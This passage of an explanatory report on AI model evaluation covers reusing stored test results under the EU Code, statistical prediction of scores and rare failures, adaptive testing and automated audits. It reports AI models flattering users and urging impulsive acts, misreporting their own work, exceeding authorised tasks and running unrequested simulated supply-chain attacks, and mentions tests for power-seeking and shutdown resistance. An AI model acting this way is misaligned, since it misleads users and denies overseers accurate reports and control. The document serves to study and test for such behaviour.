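Differences in tools are easy to see, but a change in what a model tends to do can go unnoticed until someone looks for it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. Instead, the update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

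The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Reynolds's warning about combining sound results applies here too.

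OpenAI did test the combined model. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no deployment test tracked sycophancy. User approval was a particularly poor substitute for such a test because people often enjoy agreement, so sycophancy could raise the score. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company weighed this against the positive results and released the update.

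OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update would probably have passed the Appendix 2 test. OpenAI foresaw no new way for the model to cause serious harm, the scores were fine, and nobody had measured a change in propensity. The testers' unease might count as "other reasonable grounds" for concern on a strict reading, but it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the update. Sycophancy may also fall outside the Code's list of required risks, although the Code names public mental health among the areas that developers should consider. The withdrawn version even satisfies the date rule for a reference model, since it was on the market before July 2025. Only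 the bar on models with other reasonable grounds for concern would exclude it.

OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and held it back in September 2026. This time it had compared the two models' behaviour before the planned release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools when doing so could create safety risks.

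These accounts draw heavily on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they are closer to one source than to three. They also give no rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much worse the model was. But it is clear enough that the model was worse to apply the Code's test. OpenAI knew of a difference in propensity that could increase the risk, so GPT-6.1 Astra could not have counted as similarly safe for loss of control, even if its capability scores had matched its predecessor's.

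After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise, though the reports contain no statement that the promise led to it. OpenAI ran fresh tests in both cases, but only the 2026 tests included the behaviour that changed, so the two cases don't show that fresh tests work better than stored ones.

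### A direct comparison of unrequested attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made the kind of comparison that the score condition leaves out. It gave OpenAI models simulated tasks, which put no real system at risk, and recorded whether they carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, one that goes through software other people rely on, against targets outside the assignment. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was also more likely to do so than GPT-5.5.

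AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These filters detect dangerous requests or actions and are one of the model's main protections, so the 29.2% doesn't predict how often a customer would see an attack.

It is tempting to read the figures as a measure of propensity alone, but a completed attack takes both inclination and skill:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

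The completion rates are consistent with an increase in either ability or propensity to attack. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in about 97%, and the whole increase would come from ability. If both had succeeded in half of their attempts, Sol would have tried in about 13% of runs and Astra in 58%, and the whole increase would come from propensity. The cause affects whether the remedy should be to train the model to respect the limits of its assignment or to restrict what it can reach.

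For deployment decisions, the combined rate is still more informative than a capability score because it is closer to the harm. Astra is the more capable model, so it would have failed the Code's score condition anyway. A successor with Sol's hacking scores but Astra's rate of unrequested attacks would be more worrying, because a light benchmark would show no change. A developer would learn of the increase only if it ran a test like AISI's on both models.

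### Fine-tuned derivatives

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A bank might fine-tune a general model on its own customer correspondence. The architecture stays the same and the weights may change only slightly, so a fine-tuned model seems a good candidate for the similarity test.

The GPT-4o update shows that a common origin is not enough to establish that a new model is close to a tested one. OpenAI made the update by giving an existing model new post-training, the stage that shapes behaviour after a model has learned from its main body of text. The result was in effect a derivative of a model that OpenAI already knew well, yet its behaviour changed so much that OpenAI had to withdraw it. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, so this one case is weak evidence of how often that happens.

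Some stored results should hold up better than others after fine-tuning. Capability results remain fairly reliable if the original evaluators included fine-tuning in their elicitation, as the Code suggests, because they have already looked for abilities that further training could bring out. An ordinary derivative is then less likely to exceed what they found, though one with unusual training data still might. METR's template suggests identity checks for customers whose fine-tuning data could substantially increase a model's chemical or biological abilities.

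Results on propensities and refusals are less durable, because they describe behavior that came from training and that further training can undo. The Code requires safeguards to withstand "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone trains a model to remove its refusals. A filter outside the model doesn't change when the weights do, so its results on typed requests can carry over. The filter may perform differently on the model's replies, because fine-tuning can change how they are worded.

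Developers can't run an eight-week assessment on every customer's version, but they can put the original and the derivative through the same short tests for refusals, honesty and staying within an assignment. If the bank's version behaves much like the original on all of them, the bank has reasonable grounds to rely on the older results for risks that its training data didn't touch. If refusals drop from 97% to 80%, the bank can no longer rely on the stored results for refusals.

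### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The best argument for Appendix 2 is that good evaluators are scarce. The chairs of the drafting group wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, because the legal definition of systemic risk concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will soon exceed that figure. If each one needed outside evaluators, many evaluators would spend their time on models less capable than those already on sale. The chairs also call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which suggests the regulator has little capacity for extra reports.

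A shortcut for weaker models leaves more effort for the most capable one, where a missed danger would matter most. The rule also gives developers a reason to assess that model thoroughly, since a well-documented reference model can spare them work on several smaller ones. The rule seems sensible for a model like Tern Mini.

Critics can fairly object that the developer itself decides whether its new model is close enough to a tested one. It chooses the benchmarks and decides which differences are material. If it finds the models similar enough, it does not have to invite independent evaluators, who are the people most likely to find a mistake in the comparison. The AI Office receives the developer's justification, but reading it is no substitute for testing the model. Random outside checks on a few of these models would be an inexpensive way to catch such mistakes.

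Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose each new version of Tern's model scores two points higher than the last on the break-in exercise, and Tern dismisses each increase as minor. After six versions the score has risen from 6% to 18%, just below the danger threshold of 20%, without a full assessment. The Code probably forbids this, because a reference model must have completed the full process, and a version that skipped parts of it arguably hasn't. But the chapter doesn't say so explicitly. Developers should always compare a new version with the last one they assessed in full, so that they measure the total increase since then.

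The gap in measuring propensity is the most serious objection and one of the easiest to fix. Appendix 2 could require developers to run a few tests of behaviour and safeguards on both models, in the same harness, and to treat a clear decline as disqualifying. Such tests would miss faults nobody had thought of, as OpenAI's did in 2025, but they would at least prevent a developer from reporting no known differences because it had not looked for any.

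## Predicting an untested model's risk from stored results

Tern 2 differs too much from Tern 1 for the company to assume the same level of risk. But a developer with stored results on many models can use them to predict results it doesn't have. Researchers have developed methods for three situations. In the first, the developer has a few scores for a new model and wants to estimate the others. In the second, it has tested a model thoroughly and wants to know how the model would perform on an unfamiliar task. In the third, it has tried a thousand requests without a failure and wants to know what will happen over ten million.

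### Filling in missing scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few scores reveal a lot about the rest. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built a prediction method on this pattern. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks and looked for a small set of underlying abilities that could account for the differences between models. Three abilities accounted for about 97% of the variation. One of them, a general ability that resembles a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for almost 80% by itself. To predict how a model would do on a more complex task, they used

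E_m ≈ h σ(βᵀS_m + α)

E_m is the error rate of model m on the task, and S_m is the list of its three ability values, calculated from its benchmark scores. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers find the weights β, the offset α and the scaling factor h from models that have already attempted the task. They can then predict a new model's error rate from its ordinary benchmark scores alone.

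Researchers fitted a formula to the results of 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released in the meantime. The predictions held up well, even on tasks that other researchers had thought models learn suddenly and unpredictably as they grow.

This version needs nearly complete scores on the same benchmarks for every model, and developers no longer publish such tidy data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the table. Their program, BenchPress, estimates the empty cells with

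x̂_mb = μ + r_m + c_b + u_m · v_b

The prediction for model m on benchmark b is the sum of four terms. The first three are the overall average μ, an adjustment r_m for how strong the model is, and an adjustment c_b for how easy the benchmark is. The fourth multiplies two numbers that describe the model by two that describe the benchmark, and captures patterns such as a model being better at programming than at mathematics. BenchPress computes this sum on the scale log(s/(100 − s)), where s is a percentage score. A rise from 98% to 99% is much larger on this scale than a rise from 50% to 51%.

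When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. In a test closer to a real release, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using older models' scores and a few of each model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error because the researchers counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. Some models had just over 20 scores, so ten known ones could be almost half the total.

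Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict scores from those of five similar models. It beat BenchPress when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, with a median error of 3.5 points, but not when the researchers hid the names (4.7 points). GPT-5.5 had probably memorised some of the scores, which would not help it predict those of an untested model.

A median also doesn't show how bad the worst predictions are. The typical error varied about fortyfold between models, and was larger when the table contained no model with a similar pattern of scores. The researchers therefore added a second program that estimates how reliable each prediction is. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable.

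Most of the benchmarks in the table measure abilities, but safety decisions also depend on propensities. A benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five with the weakest link to general ability, although one benchmark isn't much evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also disputes the statistics. It objects that the technique Ruan's team used to extract abilities yields no testable model of the data, and proposes an alternative that does.

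Tern can't use BenchPress on its break-in exercise yet. The table includes only benchmarks with results for at least eight models, and Tern has run the exercise on only one. It would first have to run the exercise on a range of publicly available models, but it could do that at any time between releases.

### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

A developer can also describe tasks and models on the same scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, defined 18 kinds of demand a task can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and volume of work, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". A language model used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and also rated how hard each answer was to guess. The researchers gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability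 on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability. To turn such comparisons into probabilities, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the verdicts of many decision trees, for each model:

P(success of model m) = f_m(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₉)

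The inputs d₁ to d₁₉ are the 19 ratings of the task. The model has to answer the rated questions first, so the method can't predict anything about a model that nobody has run. Once a developer has those answers, it can estimate the model's chance of success on a new task without running the model on that task.

Zhou and colleagues compared this predictor with two others. One was a language model they trained to predict success from the text of the question. The other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table shows how well each predictor separated successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the time, the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure.

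| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks absent from the fitting data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks absent from the fitting data | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings remained the most accurate. Their predicted success rates were also close to the actual ones, differing by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A developer could therefore trust an estimate of how often a model will succeed more than a forecast of which attempts will succeed.

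For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the weaker GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few questions hard enough to show where the best models fail, and that its 63 tasks missed many combinations of demands. This is a problem for risk assessment, where the strongest models usually matter most. The collection also includes few tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and none of the scales measures a propensity, though the researchers invite others to add some. Tern could rate each step of a break-in on these scales, but it should expect accuracy closer to the lowest scores in the table than the highest.

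### Estimating rare failures from the worst results in a small sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of ordinary size. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. A service that handles ten million requests should expect ten such answers, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%

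Ten rude replies in ten million would hardly matter. Ten sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn something from a test in which nothing went wrong. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refused today might succeed on the hundredth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. They measure p for every request in the test, and convert it to a score:

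ψ = −log(−log p)

Next they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of requests that score at least ψ. To forecast the worst request among a larger number n, they solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last step is to convert ψ back into a probability. The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the worst request by the same factor.

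Suppose Tern tries 1,000 requests for attack code. The worst has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it and the tenth-worst has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so Tern would probably see no attack code if it sent each request once. In natural logarithms, −log p is 11.5 for the tenth-worst request and 6.9 for the worst, a ratio of 0.6. (The real method uses all ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.) If −log p keeps shrinking by this ratio with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in a million has a 22% chance of producing attack code and the worst in ten million has a 41% chance. An attacker who finds that request can send it again if it fails.

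The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the tenth-worst request had a chance of one in a million instead, the test results would look slightly safer, but the forecast would climb faster with the number of requests, reaching 65% at ten million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

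The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, but a decision about a catastrophic failure can depend on a probability that small.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a developer can read that directly from the model's calculations. But useful instructions can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment they counted any answer that contained a key ingredient. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

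They also applied the method to propensities. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any would lead a model to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the small sample had pushed the model past 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

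### Interpolation and extrapolation

To *interpolate* is to estimate a value between cases already tested, and to *extrapolate* is to estimate one beyond them. BenchPress interpolates when it fills a gap for an average model surrounded by similar ones. The rare-failure method always extrapolates, because it makes predictions about samples larger than the one tested. Jones and colleagues checked it on samples up to about 1,000 times as large. Tern's forecast for ten million requests goes ten times further, and nobody has verified that the line stays straight at that distance.

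A model can also lie outside the tested range when every one of its scores looks ordinary. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) tests for this with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how unusual a combination of scores is:

D = √((φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ))

φ is the new model's list of scores, μ is the average list, and Σ records how much the scores vary and how closely they move together. Take two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9, one for programming and one for hacking. A model that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5. A model that scores 1.5 above average on hacking and 1.5 below on programming has a distance of 6.7, because almost no model combines the two. Predictions for the second model would be extrapolations, although other models have reached each of its scores.

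The distance reflects only what the benchmarks measure. If Tern ran them on the model alone, Tern 2 could be a short distance from older models and still have memory and command access that none of them had.

Extrapolation can work, as Ruan's team showed by predicting strong models' performance from that of weaker ones, but it is riskiest when it relies on release dates alone. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It forecast that by the beginning of 2026 agents would solve 54% of the problems with little elicitation and 87% with the best available methods. The paper warned that both figures might be too low because they left out recent gains from giving models more computing power during use. The 33-point gap between the forecasts is much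 larger than BenchPress's typical error, so using such a forecast first requires a judgment about how much effort the model's future users will put into elicitation.

### A trend that AISI had to revise

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the time horizon of models on cybersecurity tasks, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

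In November, a security team that wanted new defences ready before models could handle tasks four times as long would have allowed 16 months, the time for two doublings. By February's estimate, it had just over nine months, and judging by the two later models, it might have had even less.

AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute's own figure from three months earlier fell outside that range. Leaving out a past model only tests whether the fit relies too heavily on it, so the check can't show what the next model will do. AISI had described its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

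The institute also can't tell how far above the trend the new models are. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the institute limited how much text each model could process per task. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed a simulated attack that neither the version tested earlier nor any other model had finished. A stored result can therefore become outdated even if the model's name stays the same.

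### From prediction errors to a safety margin

The EU Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin without giving a formula. One way to choose a margin is to look at how far similar predictions have missed. For each past prediction, a developer calculates the error

eᵢ = actual riskᵢ − predicted riskᵢ

A positive error means that the prediction was too low, which is the dangerous direction. The developer puts the n errors in order from lowest to highest, picks an acceptable chance α of underestimating by more than the margin, and uses the error in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up, as the margin q. It treats the new model as below the danger threshold only if

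predicted risk + q ≤ danger threshold

Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a version of it to put 90% ranges around their predictions. If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, its error will be at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

The margin has to be much wider than the typical error. BenchPress had a median error of 4.8 points on new models with five known scores. If its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, one prediction in 20 would be too low by about 12 points or more. The real errors include more extreme misses than a bell curve would have, so a 12-point margin may not be enough.

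Suppose Tern had run its break-in exercise on 40 public models and predicted each of the newest 24 from older ones. Its largest underestimate was 13 points and its second largest was 8. The method predicts a score of 9% for Tern 2, against a threshold of 20%. For 90% confidence, Tern uses the 23rd of the 24 errors, which is 8 points, and the total of 17% is below the threshold. For 95% confidence it has to use the largest error, 13 points, and the total of 22% is above it. For 99% confidence Tern would need at least 99 past errors, so its data can't support a margin at that level at all. (The measured scores also contain sampling error, which widens the margin.)

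For rare failures, the margin for error has to be a factor that multiplies the forecast. If a forecast of one dangerous answer in ten million requests could be too low by a factor of ten, the developer should plan for ten in ten million.

### Why past errors understate the margin for a new capability

Tern's calculation assumes that Tern 2 belongs to the same population as the 24 public models. But if Tern ran all 24 in its spring harness, without memory between sessions or access to a customer's computers, the prediction errors for those models show only how well Tern can predict the effect of a stronger model, not the effect of adding memory or computer access. Including more models tested the same way wouldn't help.

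The experiment with demand ratings shows that a predictor's past accuracy can be misleading. On familiar tasks, the predictor that used demand ratings scored 0.84 and the one that used word embeddings scored 0.81. On new benchmarks, the first scored 0.75 and the second scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A developer that had looked only at familiar tasks would have given the two predictors almost the same margin.

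Developers can get a more realistic margin by making the practice predictions harder. They can hold back the newest models, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did, or a whole benchmark, as Zhou and colleagues did, and calculate the margin from the resulting errors. They should also keep the stored results recent. BenchPress predicted results for the newest third of its models better when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest.

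Even these errors reflect only kinds of novelty that have already occurred. If no model in the file has had a capability like the new one, the developer has no errors from which to calculate a margin, and even a wide margin would be a guess. Tern could reduce the problem before Tern 2 is ready by giving a few of the public models memory and command access and running the exercise again. If their scores rose by 15 points, Tern would know that its margin of 13 was too small.

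## What a rapid new test can measure

Tern has ten days to test Tern 2 itself, with the memory and command access that its stored results don't cover. In that time, a team can run a small part of a large benchmark, have a program choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, or use one AI model to probe another. Each method saves time by collecting fewer results or having people read fewer of them, so the team needs to know how much it can conclude from a few results.

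### Clean runs and close scores

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 clean runs. A team needs 3,000 clean runs to lower it to 0.1%, and three million to lower it to one in a million. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast very rare failures from near misses.

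The team has to set the number of runs beforehand. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. But if the team starts a new batch of 300 after each batch with a failure, the chance of getting a failure-free batch within ten attempts is about 40%. An accurate count includes the failures from every batch.

When some runs do fail, the usual 95% range (Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96) is

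[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate. Tern 1's 3 successes in 50 break-in attempts give a range of about 2% to 16%, which is below the 20% threshold. If Tern 2 succeeds in 6 of 50, the range is 6% to 24%, and Tern can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on. Twelve successes in 100 attempts would bring the upper end down to 19.8%, just low enough. Precision gets expensive quickly, since halving the width of the range takes about four times as many runs.

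A medical benchmark has the same difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions (92.7%) in line with current Australian clinical policy. The uncertainty range is 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result doesn't settle whether the model meets the benchmark's 95% pass mark. At the same score, the test would need about 350 questions for the whole range to fall below the mark. Two fewer correct answers would also have put the whole range below it, and the benchmark's developers had already found one faulty answer key.

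### Small subsets of a benchmark

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cut it to 100. They first recorded which questions each of a set of earlier models had answered correctly, then grouped the questions that the same models tended to get right. From each group they took the most typical question. A new model answers only these, and its estimated score is

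Σ wᵢYᵢ

where Yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and wᵢ is the share of the benchmark that question i represents. Their best version also used the answers to estimate how the model would do on the questions it skipped. The average error was under two percentage points, with less than 1% of the questions. By comparison, a plain average over 100 random questions would be off by about 3.7 points for a model that gets 70% right.

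This works because earlier models' answers show which questions are interchangeable, but a new model may not follow the same pattern. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions per new model. When the new models came from the same mix as the old ones, the tinyBenchmarks method had an error about 30% smaller than averaging scores on a random sample of questions. Choosing the questions at random and fitting a simple regression to earlier models' results reduced the error by 37%, so careful selection of questions apparently mattered less than people had assumed.

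Zhang and colleagues then used weaker models to predict stronger ones, which is what a developer does at every major release. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. The exception corrects the average instead of replacing it:

estimate = s̄ + ((N − n)/N) × (q̂_untested − q̂_tested)

Here s̄ is the new model's score on the n questions it answered, N is the size of the full benchmark, and q̂ is the average score a predictor expects on each part of the benchmark, the sampled questions and the rest. Suppose Tern 2 completes 20% of 50 tasks drawn at random from 1,000, and the predictor expected 18% on those 50 but only 14% on the rest. The sample was probably a little easy, so the estimate falls to 20 + 0.95 × (14 − 18) = 16.2%. If the predictor is too pessimistic about both parts, the estimate changes little because the error mostly cancels in the subtraction. However, the method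 helped less as the new models outperformed earlier ones by more.

Benchmarks for agents can't be shortened as much. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covered eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses, and kept only the tasks of medium difficulty, which removed 44% to 70% of them. The ranking of agents held even when the harness changed, but predictions of their actual scores got worse. This matters for Tern because its threshold is an actual score.

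Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortened benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe everywhere. They advise evaluators to run the short version with the same harness, prompts and judge as the full one, because a new setup can change the score by itself.

### Tests that adapt to the model

A question that a model is almost certain to get right tells the evaluator very little. Adaptive tests, which come from computer-based exams for people, avoid wasting time on such questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted the idea to language models with a method called Fluid Benchmarking:

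1. From the results of earlier models (102 in their experiments), estimate each question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.
2. Give the new model a question and estimate its ability θ from the answer.
3. Choose the unused question that is most informative for a model of that ability.
4. Update θ and repeat until the budget of questions runs out.

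The chance of a correct answer and the information in a question are

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) and I = a²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. A question it would get right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much. Doubling a question's discrimination quadruples its information. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√ΣI, so at equal discrimination, 25 questions with even odds give the same precision as about 130 that the model would get right 95% of the time.

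Using a fiftieth of the questions on MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues got steadier results than random sampling and better predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark. With ten questions per benchmark, their predicted ranks were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier subset method. With 100 questions, their error was only slightly smaller than that of tinyBenchmarks, at 8.7 places compared with 9.8. They tested partly trained versions of six open models, which are much weaker than any model a developer would now worry about releasing.

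Later versions mostly change how the test picks questions and when it ends. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes ATLAS, which picks each question at random from the five most informative and uses about 90% fewer questions than the full benchmarks. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) ends the test once the standard error falls below a preset limit.

Adaptive tests can take longer, despite using fewer questions. If one break-in attempt takes three hours, Tern can run 50 at once and finish the same afternoon. Running them one after another would take more than six days. Tern also couldn't build an adaptive version of the exercise, because it has results from only one model and can't estimate which parts are hard. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that new benchmarks and safety-critical tests may lack such estimates.

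Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran Fluid Benchmarking on six established safety benchmarks and checked how well its short tests reproduced each full benchmark's ranking of ten models. In the table, a score of 1 means that the short test and the full benchmark ranked the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | All questions | Questions used | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
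|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Asking six questions instead of 5,694 shortens the test by 99.9%. But on SafetyBench, the adaptive method never reached 0.90, while choosing questions at random reached it with about 556.

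A developer also needs to know how often a model fails, not just how it ranks, because the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous to release. Six questions can't establish that rate. Even six safe answers to randomly chosen questions would be compatible with a failure rate of 39%, and the adaptive questions aren't a random sample. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed subsets, they dropped questions that nearly all models had answered the same way. This makes sense for ranking, but it removes questions that could reveal a new model failing where nearly all earlier models had been safe. Their benchmarks consist of single exchanges, so the savings may not carry over to testing an agent that works for hours.

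### Audits by other AI models

Automated auditing replaces the fixed list of questions with a conversation. A person describes a concern in plain language, such as a model that hides its mistakes from customers. An auditor model then plays the customer, simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and follows up on suspicious answers. A judge model reads the transcripts and scores them. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works roughly this way across many concerns at once. Its companion, Bloom, generates many scenarios to measure how often a single behaviour occurs.

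A rapid audit mainly saves human labour. A team can start 1,000 conversations in the evening and read the worst of them the next morning. An audit can also cover propensities that no benchmark measures. OpenAI could have audited the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for flattery without first writing a test set, though someone would have had to think of testing for it.

The judge adds its own errors, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose Tern 2 misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of bad conversations but also flags 2% of good ones. It will flag about 9 bad conversations and 20 good ones, so the apparent rate is 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. If Tern knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

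true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

That gives (2.9 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 1%. People have to label a sample of the transcripts to find the judge's error rates. Reading the 29 flagged conversations would show which were false alarms, but estimating how many bad conversations the judge missed requires reading a sample of those it passed.

Ling and colleagues describe several methods that use human labels to correct an automated judge in this way, and they warn that a judge with good average accuracy can still make errors on particular kinds of case. Zhang and colleagues note that a judge may also favour models that resemble it. This could bias the grades when a developer uses one of its own models to grade the next.

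Even if the judge makes no mistakes, an audit doesn't measure how often customers will see problems. The auditor tries to provoke problems and most customers don't, so a problem that appears in 1% of audit conversations could appear in far less than 1% of ordinary ones. The audit rate is more useful for comparing Tern 2 with Tern 1, provided that both are tested with the same auditor, judge and scenarios.

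### Ten runs out of 122

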